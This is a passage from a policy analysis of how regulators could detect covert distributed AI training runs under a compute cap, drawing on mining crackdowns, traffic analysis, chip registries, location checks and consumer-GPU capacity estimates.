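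AI servers would still produce heat and fan noise, as mining machines do. In Malaysia, however, these clues seem to have worked only at close range, through neighbours or through officials who already had a district or building in mind. Drones can confirm a suspicion about one shop, but they are not a way to screen a million businesses. A neighbour's noise complaint would also reveal no violation if the tenant could show that the server room was lawful.

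Informants helped find mining farms in both Iran and China, and may work better against a distributed training run. An engineer who manages the run could expose all of it, while a mosque caretaker in Iran could expose only one farm.

There is little evidence that miners were found from their electricity load alone. China instructed power companies to watch for abnormal use, and TNB now has smart meters, but none of the published totals shows how many sites were found from an unusual load curve rather than through theft, tips or pool connections. That figure would be the most useful one for AI verification, because a developer that pays its electricity bills would find a flat load harder to avoid than any other clue. A utility that has searched for miners could probably calculate the figure from its case files.

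### How much remains hidden

Anyone can estimate how much Bitcoin mining exists, even if every miner keeps silent. The network sets a difficulty, D, which determines how many guesses it takes on average to find a block. If blocks arrive every t seconds on average, the hash rate is approximately

hash rate ≈ D × 2³² ÷ t

The network adjusts the difficulty, D, about every two weeks to keep the average time between blocks, t, near 600 seconds. Philpot's recent figure of about 940 EH/s for the worldwide hash rate corresponds to a difficulty of around 131 trillion. Both D and the arrival times of blocks are public, so a government that bans mining can see whether the worldwide hash rate has dropped.

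Even for mining, the estimate of total hash rate is imprecise because the number of blocks found each day varies by chance. The average is about 144, and the daily count typically varies by 12, or 8%. Averaging over 30 days reduces the error to about 1.5%, or 14 EH/s at the present total. An efficient hidden mine drawing 13 MW would add about 0.65 EH/s, which is too little to detect in the total. Inspectors could therefore use the estimate to tell that a ban has failed on a large scale, but not to find a single site.

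The network's total hash rate also does not show where the machines are. In December 2025, during inspections in Xinjiang, the head of a chip company said that the network had lost about 100 EH/s in a day and estimated that at least 400,000 machines had shut down in China. TheEnergyMag checked this against the hash rates that individual pools report. Two pools serving mainly North American miners had lost about 200 EH/s between them while cold weather was causing power cuts in the United States. Nearly all the capacity returned within days. The lasting loss was closer to 20 EH/s, mostly at one pool of Chinese origin, though some Xinjiang miners may have switched off during the inspections and then returned.

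A government can know the world's total mining capacity to within a few per cent and still not know its own country's share to within a factor of three. Philpot puts Iran at 7 EH/s in mid-2025, and Tavanir's official spoke of 2,000 MW of illegal machines that same year. Together these figures imply almost 290 joules per trillion guesses, nearly three times what a popular machine from 2016 needs. Either Tavanir overstated the load, or many Iranian miners appear under other countries, or much of the hardware was mining other currencies.

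A secret training run doesn't add to any public total. The nearest substitute is a count of the chips manufacturers have sold, which doesn't show how the chips are being used. A verifier who found no hidden sites could not tell whether none existed or the search had failed, whereas China's mining authorities could at least see that something was wrong with a reading of zero.

### Where a training run differs from a mine

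Some other differences favour the verifier. Miners can use simple, specialised machines or ordinary graphics cards, and Iran's illegal machines reportedly arrived by boat. Advanced AI chips come from a few factories and are much harder to buy in bulk without leaving a record. Training also needs far more communication than mining. Even the 100 megabits a second that Rahman considers sufficient in theory is over 3,000 times the average flow from a Jiangsu address. Each mine can work alone, so arresting one miner doesn't affect the others, whereas a raid on one training site could lead investigators to the other sites.

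Other differences favour the evader, starting with the hardware. A Bitcoin machine can only mine, so finding one where mining is illegal proves the offence, but a server with eight H100s is an ordinary business purchase and is not by itself proof of a violation.

Training traffic is also harder to recognise than mining traffic, though it is heavier. Jiangsu's investigators could start from the known servers of mining pools. Some open projects that train models through a blockchain publish similar information about their participants, but a secret run can use unlisted private addresses. Investigators would have to distinguish its exchanges by size or timing from the other large transfers that businesses make.

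Investigators have years to find a mining site because mining continues for as long as it pays, and even a late discovery stops the offence. TNB needed more than five years to identify the 13,827 premises, an average of about 200 a month. A training run ends after some months or perhaps two years, and the developer keeps the model. To enforce a compute cap, a verifier would have to find and link enough sites before the run finished, which none of these campaigns against mining had to do.

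## Network traffic between the sites

Unlike Jiangsu's cryptocurrency mining pools, a secret training run has no known servers, so a regulator or internet provider would have to recognise it from the size, timing and destinations of its transfers. Low-communication training has made those transfers small enough for an ordinary broadband line. Nobody has published a test of whether an outsider could identify them.

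### How much each site sends

If every site sends one compressed update at each synchronisation, then

average traffic per site = (parameters × bytes per parameter) ÷ (compression factor × time between synchronisations)

In Rahman's simulation of distributed training, a run of 10²⁵ operations on small sites uses a model of 160 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, a full update is 320 gigabytes (GB) and would take about seven hours to send at 100 megabits a second. Compressed 150-fold, it is about 2.1 GB and would take just under three minutes. A 400-gigabit link inside a data centre would carry the compressed update in less than a twentieth of a second. The average American home connection, which Rahman gives as 310 megabits a second down and 57 up, would take about five minutes to upload it and one minute to download a reply of the same size.

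The average over a day depends on how often the sites synchronise. These figures assume that a central server returns the combined update in an equally compact form:

| Time between synchronisations | Average traffic each way | Data per day each way |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 41 megabits a second | 440 GB |
| 38 minutes | 7.5 megabits a second | 81 GB |
| 2 hours | 2.4 megabits a second | 26 GB |

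The top row is close to Rahman's own figure of less than 40 megabits a second at each small site for a run above 10²⁵ operations. The middle row is comparable to one or two high-definition video streams.

Under this formula, a site with 16 chips sends as much data per exchange as one with 16,000, so dividing the same hardware among more sites raises the total traffic without reducing what each site sends. If the 625 sites in the earlier example all exchanged updates with one server every 38 minutes, that server would handle an average of about 4.7 gigabits a second in each direction. If they all sent at once over 100-megabit lines, it would briefly receive more than 60 gigabits a second. That much traffic would stand out at an office but not at a large commercial data centre.

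### What two public runs sent

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) provides early measurements from a 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet in late 2024. Servers with eight H100s each computed for about 38 minutes between synchronisations. The median synchronisation took 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States, 382 seconds when some were in Europe, and 469 seconds when the group also included Asia. Some of the global synchronisations took up to twice the median.

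The developers sent updates at one byte per parameter, or about 10 GB for the whole model. The servers passed pieces of the update around a ring, which required each server to send almost twice the update's size. With 14 servers, the most that took part at once, each would have sent about 19 GB. Each global exchange lasted nearly eight minutes, so a server would have averaged more than 300 megabits a second, then sent very little for 38 minutes. Each server also sent a short signal every two seconds to show that it was still running. The run included roughly 900 exchanges over six weeks, so an observer who knew where to look could have seen this pattern many times.

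*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a newer run that exchanged updates more often, the 72-billion-parameter run whose 146-fold compression Rahman cites. Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, contributed to each round. They computed for 20 minutes, then paused for an average of 70 seconds to exchange updates.

The compression sends only the 64 largest values in each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. An update for the whole model is about 2 GB. The 146-fold figure is therefore relative to 4-byte values. If the 150-fold compression in the 160-billion-parameter example is also relative to 4-byte values, each exchange doubles to 4.3 GB and takes nearly six minutes at 100 megabits a second, which is still manageable on a broadband line.

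Each Covenant participant uploaded its own update but downloaded those of all the other contributors, about 16 in an average round. That makes roughly 30 GB of downloads every 21 minutes, or an average of about 200 megabits a second down and 12 up. The reported 70-second pause is hard to reconcile with these volumes. Lidin and colleagues assume limits of 500 megabits a second down and 110 up, but at 110 megabits a second, a 2 GB upload alone takes more than two minutes. Either the real connections were faster than those limits or the 70 seconds excludes part of the transfer.

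### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides the content of an update, but an observer on the line can still see each packet's size and direction, and the time since the previous packet. Internet providers already use this kind of information. *Taming Volatility* (2025), a study of traffic classification, explains that QUIC, an encrypted protocol that carries a significant share of internet traffic, forces operators to identify services from the statistics of a connection instead of its contents. It adds that traffic changes a great deal over the day, which makes classifiers that rely on these statistics less stable.

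Companies routinely connect their offices through virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted tunnels, so encryption is not a sign of concealment. INTELLECT-1's servers used a VPN mainly because their software required private network addresses.

An observer can learn little about a model from the volume of traffic. A transfer of 2.1 GB could be the compressed update of a model with 160 billion parameters or the uncompressed update of a model with about one billion. An observer who doesn't know the compression factor can't use volume to distinguish a run that breaks a compute cap from a university project.

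No single company sees all the traffic. A site's internet provider can count the data on the customer's line and can often record which addresses the customer contacts, when, and how much data passes. Providers commonly record only a sample of packets, and countries have different rules on how long providers may keep the records and who may demand them. If the sites use different providers, each provider has only some of the records, and if some sites are abroad, some of the records are too.

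How participants exchange data also affects who can detect a run. Covenant's participants exchanged updates through online storage run by Cloudflare, an internet services company, so they did not have to connect to one another. Their internet providers would have seen encrypted transfers to Cloudflare, which serves a vast number of ordinary businesses. Cloudflare was much better placed to detect the run, because it could see a group of accounts receiving files of the same size every 21 minutes and the same group of computers downloading them.

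A large AI company may not need an outside provider. Kryś and colleagues say large cloud companies could connect their data centres using "dark fibre", unused cable already in the ground across the United States. Douillard says existing connections between data centres can supply what Google's four-region run needed, without custom construction. So even a run between large sites might not require any new cable that an observer could notice.

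### Training traffic among backups and video

Regulators and verifiers would look for many sites exchanging similar volumes of data at regular times, day and night, for months. Most household traffic looks different. Video is mostly downloaded, with a peak in the evening, while backups are mostly uploaded, often at night. File sharing moves data in both directions, but among changing addresses and at irregular times.

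Business traffic resembles training traffic more closely. A company that copies its databases between branches sends similar volumes to the same addresses on a schedule. A retail chain's shops may all upload their sales figures at closing time and download the same software update overnight. The ratio of uploads to downloads is not a reliable test either, because participants in a run with a central server may send and receive equal amounts, while Covenant's participants downloaded about 16 times as much as they uploaded.

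A strict common rhythm would be a much better clue. Suppose the sites all start a large upload within the same two minutes of every 40-minute cycle, while an unrelated customer starts one large upload per cycle at a random moment. The customer has a 1 in 20 chance of matching the sites in any one cycle, and a 1 in 3.2 million chance of matching them five times in a row. Among ten million such customers, about three would still match after five cycles, or a little over three hours, and almost certainly none would after ten.

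Real customers' traffic is less random than that, because automatic transfers run on timers. But many timers start on the hour, and a 38-minute cycle soon drifts out of step with an hourly one. A bigger problem is that the calculation starts with a known site, whose timetable investigators can compare with everyone else's. Without one, they would have to compare every pair of customers across all the providers involved.

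The calculation also depends on the sites sending data in bursts and in step with each other. Streaming DiLoCo eliminates the bursts, and Decoupled DiLoCo lets the sites run at different paces, so together they remove much of the regular traffic pattern that an observer would look for.

### Laboratory tests on encrypted training traffic

The closest experiments come from research on federated learning, in which devices such as phones train a shared model without handing over their data. As in DiLoCo, each device trains for a while and then sends an update. Researchers have tested whether an eavesdropper can work out what kind of model the devices are training.

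In *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) simulated a federated learning server and its clients on a single PC and recorded the traffic, sometimes with web browsing in the background. They trained classifiers on 16 recordings to distinguish convolutional neural networks, which are common in image recognition, from recurrent neural networks, which process sequences. On 23 further recordings, their best classifier made no mistakes, and two others made one mistake each (95.7% accuracy).

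In *FLARE*, a follow-up that used real devices, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) connected a small Nvidia computer, a laptop and a MacBook to a server over encrypted Wi-Fi and recorded the traffic at the access point. They scored the results with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 100% when there are neither. When the classifier had been trained on every type of model in the test, it scored 99% for convolutional networks and 98% for recurrent ones. When the test included unfamiliar models, the scores fell to 91% and 88%, and about 15% of the recordings the classifier labelled as convolutional were something else.

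These results show that encrypted training traffic can carry a recognisable pattern. But the eavesdropper already knew that the devices were training and could separate their traffic, whereas a regulator would have to find a few hundred sites among millions of customers. Neither experiment included transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. Shuvo and colleagues got their best results from recordings of roughly four to seven minutes, and accuracy fell as longer recordings included idle periods. A recording that short could fall entirely within one of INTELLECT-1's 38-minute gaps.

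No one has published an attempt to find a split training run of a large language model in ordinary internet traffic. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed identifying decentralised training attempts as an open research question, and two years later Rahman still treats it as one. Such an experiment would not be especially hard to set up. A university network or a willing provider could mix the recorded traffic of a public run with a few weeks of its customers' traffic records, then measure how many false alarms a classifier raises.

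### Whether provider monitoring is worth having

Kryś and colleagues see some promise in monitoring traffic volumes and addresses if cloud providers share their data. Rahman is more pessimistic and recommends against having internet providers monitor traffic. He rates its effectiveness against both states and other developers "very low" and its burden on everyone else medium. His main reason is that a small site needs less bandwidth than an average American household already has, so its traffic is too small to attract attention. Rahman and Kryś's team both accept that a developer could disguise the traffic pattern, and Rahman expects this not to slow training.

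The two assessments concern somewhat different tasks. Kryś and colleagues discuss a developer who splits a run among cloud providers. Each provider already knows which of its customers rent AI chips, so there are relatively few traffic records to compare. In Rahman's case, an internet provider has to search all its customers, including homes and offices whose contents it doesn't know. The same method could therefore be useful for comparing the cloud providers' records but useless for searching all of an internet provider's customers.

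More confident claims about detecting runs split among cloud providers rely on more than traffic. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites Seferis and Fist's argument that such splitting is detectable, but notes that detection depends on each provider recognising training on its own chips. Detection fails if a customer can make training look like other work.

Rahman's low rating seems right for a general search. The expected traffic is modest, much business traffic resembles it, and the newest training methods produce less regular traffic than some older ones. Monitoring by internet providers also gets little attention in proposals for international agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals for finding hidden computing capacity. Two include cyber or signals intelligence (the interception of communications), and the comparison has no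 separate category for internet providers.

Traffic records could be much more useful for linking a known site to others. The site's network equipment may show which addresses it contacts and when, and its internet provider may hold older records. If the addresses belong to a storage service or VPN company, investigators can ask that company which other customers use the same account or files. Each request covers a named customer, so it requires far less intrusive powers than a search of everyone's traffic. A request could still fail if the company keeps no records or is in a country that won't cooperate.

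### Bandwidth caps for everyone

A government could try to make distributed training impractical by capping everyone's internet speed. Rahman rates such caps as highly effective against non-state developers if imposed, but calls the burden on the public extreme and recommends against them.

The cap would have to be very low. Limiting connections to 10 megabits a second would cut the average American home's download speed by 97% and its upload speed by more than 80%. Even then, in Rahman's simulation, a developer could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations by spending about 90 times as much on hardware as at 100 megabits. A cap on homes alone would achieve little, because a site with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips can easily afford a business connection. The government would have to slow down businesses as well, or audit every customer who asked for an exemption.

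*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) lists limits on the network links of declared AI data centres among existing verification proposals. Such limits would not affect the public, because inspectors would know which cables to monitor.

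## Chip purchases and ownership records

Dividing a training run among small sites scatters the chips without reducing their number. The number usually rises, because split training is less efficient. In Rahman's simulation, a developer who keeps every site within 16 H100-equivalents needs 34 sites, with 544 chips in all, to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about two years. One ordinary cluster could do the same job with about 200 of those chips. The cheapest hardware that he found for four sizes of run implies these totals:

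| Operations in the run | Small sites | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 32 H100s |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 544 GH200s (as fast as H100s, with more memory) |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵, as for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | 31,250 A100s |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | about 75,300 H100s |

A developer who wanted to finish in six months would need at least four times as many chips. Even then, the smaller runs would take a tiny share of the world's supply. For example, 544 chips are about one in 37,000 of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips Epoch AI has counted. A verifier could not expect to notice a purchase that small from its size alone.

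### From the factory to the reseller

AI chips are easiest to count before they leave the factory. TSMC makes the processor and then mounts it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC also dominates this packaging, with no rival of comparable scale, and that the memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A verifier with access to these firms' records could check them against one another. If the memory makers had shipped enough stacks for a million chips and TSMC reported packaging 900,000, the verifier would need to find out what happened to the remaining memory.

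Koopmanschap and Barten think it is technically feasible to track every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored building. They also expect nobody to be able to build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years. Their analysis leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, which could be large because chip companies guard their customer lists and production figures.

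After packaging, many more firms handle the chips. Server makers build them into servers, often eight to a machine. The largest cloud companies order tens of thousands of chips at a time, while smaller customers usually buy through distributors and resellers. An ordinary order for these sellers is two servers, with 16 H100s in total. The first buyer may sell the servers second-hand, and the manufacturer may never learn who has them. Most of these sales leave an invoice, but the invoices are in the files of thousands of companies in many countries.

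### Known owners, unknown addresses

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the remaining 4.5 million into 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million with other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown. The count excludes gaming cards. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

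The bound helps rule out a secret cluster of several million chips, but it is much less useful for ruling out a split run. A million chips is 13 times what the largest run in the table would need, and more than 1,800 times what the run of 10²⁵ operations would need. The million untraced chips probably belong to many unrelated buyers, so no single developer is likely to hold most of them. But a developer could also use traced chips. A company with a million chips on record could move 544 of them to small offices, leaving only 0.05% of its stock unaccounted for.

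Ownership records also leave the locations of most chips unknown. The sites that Epoch had located held only about 3 million chips. Even if all of those had known owners, more than 12 million others would have a known owner but no publicly known address. Epoch's newer figure of 45% suggests a smaller gap, but it measures computing power rather than chips, so it isn't directly comparable with the ownership figures.

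For a domestic regulator, a missing address is an easier problem than an unknown owner, because the regulator can order a known owner to list its sites and then send an inspector to check some of them. For a foreign verifier without treaty powers, the two problems are closer to equally serious.

### Evidence from chip smuggling

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and manufacturers, customs officers and prosecutors all have reasons to watch for violations. The amount of smuggling therefore gives some idea of how many chips can change hands even when the authorities are looking for them.

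In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Rahman prices an H100 at $25,000, or about $41,000 with its share of the server. At the higher price, $2.5 billion would buy about 61,000 H100s, not far short of the 75,300 in the table. The real number may be lower because newer chips cost more. The charges are also allegations of a conspiracy and don't establish how many chips were delivered.

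Other cases suggest that this one was unusual only in size. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes a November 2025 indictment of three Chinese nationals for allegedly smuggling chips through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. US Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At $41,000 a chip, $100 million buys about 2,400 H100s, more than four times the number of chips in the 10²⁵ run.

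These are only the networks that somebody noticed, so they give a minimum size for the trade. They are also poor evidence about methods of detection, because Asianet Newsable does not explain how investigators learned of either prosecuted case. A tip from an employee would support paying informants, while a discrepancy in shipping papers would support better records. In a separate case, a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its AI model. The finding may help with future export policy, but it came too late to prevent the training.

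Unlike a smuggler, a developer planning a split run at home can buy chips lawfully and doesn't need to move them across a border or through a chain of front companies. The smuggling figures therefore probably understate how many chips a domestic buyer could collect without attracting attention. But the developer has to keep the chips hidden until the run ends, while a smuggler has to hide them only until they reach a country that won't seize them.

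Ansari argues more generally that export controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and whether it has been shipped on through a third country, but that the controls provide no way to do either.

### A register of every chip

A chip registry would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or retire an AI chip. Seven of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations. Rahman expects a registry combined with location checks to work well against companies and other non-state developers, and moderately well against states, with little burden on everyone else.

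The only new hardware feature the basic version needs is a serial number that is hard to alter. Every seller, including second-hand dealers, would have to report sales, because a single unreported sale makes a chip's ownership record wrong. The system also needs some way to confirm that retired chips are no longer usable. If a company with a million chips scraps 1% of them each year, or 10,000 chips, falsely listing another 544 as scrap would raise the figure by only about 5%. Inspectors could demand to see the discarded chips or watch their destruction.

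A registry would help inspectors link sites to a common owner as well as find them. Inspectors who found a room with 16 chips could look up the serial numbers and learn who bought the chips, which dealer sold them, and what other chips the buyer owned. If the chips were not in the registry, the owner would have broken a rule whether or not the room was part of a larger run.

### Checking location by signal delay

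A registry contains what owners report. To test those reports from a distance, a server at a known place could send a chip a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key and return at once. Because the signal has a maximum speed, the time it takes limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel.

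The method fails if the owner can copy the chip's key, because a computer at the approved address could then answer for a chip somewhere else. The chip therefore needs a key that can't be copied off it, as well as firmware (built-in software) that can answer the request. Rahman points out that chips already sold can't gain these functions unless they shipped with suitable firmware.

He also argues that location reports would let the authorities find the sites of a split run. That seems too optimistic for checks based on network delay alone. Two offices ten kilometres apart differ by at most about 0.1 milliseconds in round-trip time, and ordinary internet delays often vary by more than that. A delay check could confirm that 544 chips were somewhere around Chicago, but not whether they were in one hall or 34 offices. It suits export control, where the main concern is which country a chip is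 in. For a split run inside one country, it would have to be combined with registered addresses and visits.

Rahman adds that the authorities would notice if a large number of chips stopped reporting. That may be true of the biggest runs in the table, but a few hundred chips that stop reporting among millions could just as well be broken, switched off or in storage.

Rahman also discusses "offline licensing", under which a chip would stop working unless its owner regularly renewed its licence. A companion proposal, "fixed set", would allow high-bandwidth connections only within approved groups of chips. Rahman says fixed set would directly block the between-site exchanges that DiLoCo depends on. This is doubtful, because those exchanges can fit through a household broadband connection, so a limit designed for the fast links inside a data centre might not block them.

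### Chips already sold

Software can do part of this work on existing chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool estimates a chip's location from operating data and signal delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*) and covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of Epoch's 20.2 million. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

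The requirement covers identifiable cloud companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia, but not a company that bought servers from a reseller last year and has no reason to install the tool.

Replacing the existing stock with chips that have better safeguards would take years. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip operation counters, which are more demanding than location checks, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough. Meanwhile, older chips remain good enough for a split run. In Rahman's simulation, the A100 is the cheapest choice for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, because it has a low price and a lot of memory for its speed. Newer training methods can also mix chip generations, so a developer could add old, unregistered chips to a declared set of new ones and exceed a training threshold without the regulator knowing.

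A law could still require owners to register the chips they already have. The regulator could then compare their declarations with manufacturers' records of first sales and ask each first buyer to account for any missing chips. This would work best for recent, large sales. Chips that have changed hands several times, or whose first buyer has gone out of business, would be much harder to find.

### US bills on tracking and rewards

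The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips before export. The version introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose this requirement, which also covered re-export and transfer within a foreign country, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. A House committee approved an amended version 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

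In early December 2026, the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Congress still had to pass the whole package. This version of the bill would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users.

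The bill's main weakness against split training is that it concerns exports. It would not apply to an American developer who bought chips at home and placed them in American offices, or to chips already abroad that were not moved. It would mostly help against a foreign developer who relied on newly exported chips.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report illegal exports. An informant whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls within the Commerce Department, would have 120 days to open a secure channel for reports. It would have to investigate credible reports within 60 days, and employers could not retaliate against staff who made them, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

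The Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House, where it was held at the desk, according to wtfvote.us. A House committee had approved a companion bill 43 to 1 in April, according to FastDemocracy. The bill is not among the three chip measures that Eastland lists as part of the defence package.

Rahman proposes a parallel reward for reporting unauthorised training runs, modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for financial fraud, which also pays 10% to 30% of the fine and has recovered billions of dollars. The reward suits split runs well because they involve so many employees. However, California's law on frontier AI sets a maximum penalty of $1 million, so the same formula would pay at most $300,000, which may not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk a career. A fixed minimum reward would avoid this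 problem. No American reward programme would easily reach an employee of a foreign government's secret project.

### Small purchases and split deposits

Compute structuring is named after the practice of splitting bank deposits, which Rahman points out anti-money-laundering investigators can detect. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a customer with $50,000 might make six smaller deposits to avoid a report. Banks can catch this because they know who their customers are, add up each person's cash transactions over the day, and must also report suspicious patterns below the limit. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is itself a crime, even if the money was legally obtained.

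Chip sales have no comparable system. A reseller who sells 16 H100s to each of three companies has no general duty to find out whether the same person controls all three, and a second reseller can't see the first one's sales. If the million unaccounted-for chips had all been sold in lots of 16, there would be 62,500 such sales, and the 34 purchases for a 10²⁵ run would be about one in 1,800 of them. To identify those 34, investigators would need to know who really owns the buyers and where the money came from, and they would need a rule that counts purchases under common control together.

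Payments may be easier to trace than chips. Rahman thinks procurement on this scale is easy to detect when private companies in market economies do it. That is plausible for the Llama-sized run, which needs hardware worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but less so for the 10²⁵ run, which needs less than $1 million of hardware per site. Either sum could also go unnoticed among a large AI company's ordinary chip orders. Only two of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include financial intelligence, although payments are among the few traces that could connect sites with different tenants, suppliers and internet providers.

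An investigator who finds one suspicious site could trace the seller's invoice to the bank account that paid it, then look for other purchases made from that account. A careful developer could use a separate company and account for each site, but someone would still have to fund them all. With 34 sites, there would be 34 sets of transfers that investigators could trace to the same source.

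## Consumer graphics cards and small company fleets

Chip registries and manufacturers' records mostly concern AI chips built for data centres. A gaming graphics card does the same kind of arithmetic, more slowly and with less memory, and anyone can buy one in a shop. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues found no reason in principle why a developer couldn't train a model by linking many gaming cards, but they judged it infeasible at the time across a very large number of scattered computers. If it became feasible, they wrote, governments might have to rely more on tools other than compute governance.

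In 2025, Kryś and colleagues asked for a precise estimate of the computing power that someone could pool from consumer cards and from small and medium-sized clusters. Nobody appears to have published one. The nearest attempt is Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), which considers the world's stock of AI chips, the largest volunteer computing project and the value of Bitcoin's machines, but not gaming cards. An older estimate, AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), multiplied yearly spending on graphics chips by their speed per dollar and the share probably still working. The result was about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, with a range of 1.4 to 7.8 × 10²¹, but it combines gaming cards with data-centre chips.

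### A rough count of gaming cards

The market research firm Jon Peddie Research tracks shipments of desktop graphics cards. *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) reports shipments of 44.8 million cards in 2025 and 11.2 million in the third quarter of 2026. The firm's recent forecasts of the installed base range from 152 million cards, reported in HotHardware's *Intel Arc Captures Discrete GPU Market Share Amid Panic Buying Spree*, to 193 million by 2030, in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026). These forecasts are not counts of today's cards, but the shipment figures support the range. If cards last four years, sales at the 2025 rate would sustain a stock of about 180 million. A reasonable estimate of the cards in use today is therefore 150 to 190 million, excluding laptops.

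Most of these cards are modest. Mid-range models such as the RTX 3060 and 4060 filled the top places in the December 2025 hardware survey by Steam, the main online shop for PC games, according to TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5070 begins 2026* (2026). If the cards average 10 to 30 trillion operations a second, their combined speed is 1.5 to 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 1.5 to 5.8 million H100-equivalents. That average is an assumption, and its upper end is probably generous. The total overlaps with AI Impacts' range and is about a tenth to somewhat over a third of the nearly 16 million H100-equivalents of AI chips that Epoch AI counted in late 2025.

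Far fewer cards have enough memory to be of much use. In November 2026, 35% of the computers in Steam's survey had 8 gigabytes (GB) of graphics memory, 17% had 16 GB and only 2.3% had 24 GB, down from 5.4% a month earlier, according to the Chinese news report *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (IT之家, 2026). The report attributes such shifts to the spread of new mainstream cards, but more than half of the 24 GB cards can't have disappeared in a month, so a change in who answered the survey is more likely. Similarly, the RTX 5070's share jumped from 2.87% to 9.42% in February 2026. In *GeForce RTX 5070 is the world's most popular gaming GPU* (2026), TweakTown suspects that the jump came from extra responses from Asian internet cafés during the Chinese New Year holiday.

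Applying both monthly figures to the desktop stock gives these ranges:

| Part of the stock | Cards | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All desktop gaming cards | 150–190 million | 1.5–5.8 million |
| Cards with 24 GB | 3.5–10 million | 0.3–0.8 million |
| The same cards, available eight hours a day | 3.5–10 million | 0.1–0.3 million |

The lower rows assume 80 trillion operations a second per card. They leave out the few cards with more than 24 GB of memory, and Steam's percentages include laptops, so the figures could be off by a factor of two or more. Workstation cards, which engineers and film studios buy for their larger memory, are also missing, because Steam surveys gamers and Epoch AI counts only Nvidia's flagship AI chips.

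### How many cards make 10²⁵ operations

The RTX 4090, the top gaming card of the previous generation, performs 82.58 trillion operations a second and has 24 GB of memory, according to *FusionAI* (2023), a proposal for training on consumer cards. At 30% of the rated speed, the share Epoch AI assumes for a large data centre, one card running all year would perform

82.58 × 10¹² × 0.30 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁰ operations

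A run of 10²⁵ operations would then need about 12,800 cards if splitting the work wasted no compute. If splitting wasted two thirds of the compute, the run would need about 38,400. Splitting the same run across 34 sites wasted roughly that share in Rahman's simulation, where 37% of the compute was effective.

The loss grows as the number of sites rises. Published experiments suggest that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5, and Epoch AI's simple extrapolation to 10,000 sites implies that a run would need six times as much compute as in one cluster. At that rate, the run would need about 77,000 cards. *FusionAI* lists a second speed, twice the first, for two other Nvidia cards, which probably reflects their special circuits for AI arithmetic. If the 4090 has the same advantage, all these card counts would halve.

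None of these totals is large compared with the market. Shops and computer makers buy about 47 million cards a year, so 38,400 cards is about seven hours of sales, though most of the cards sold are much slower than a 4090.

### Memory, home connections and idle hours

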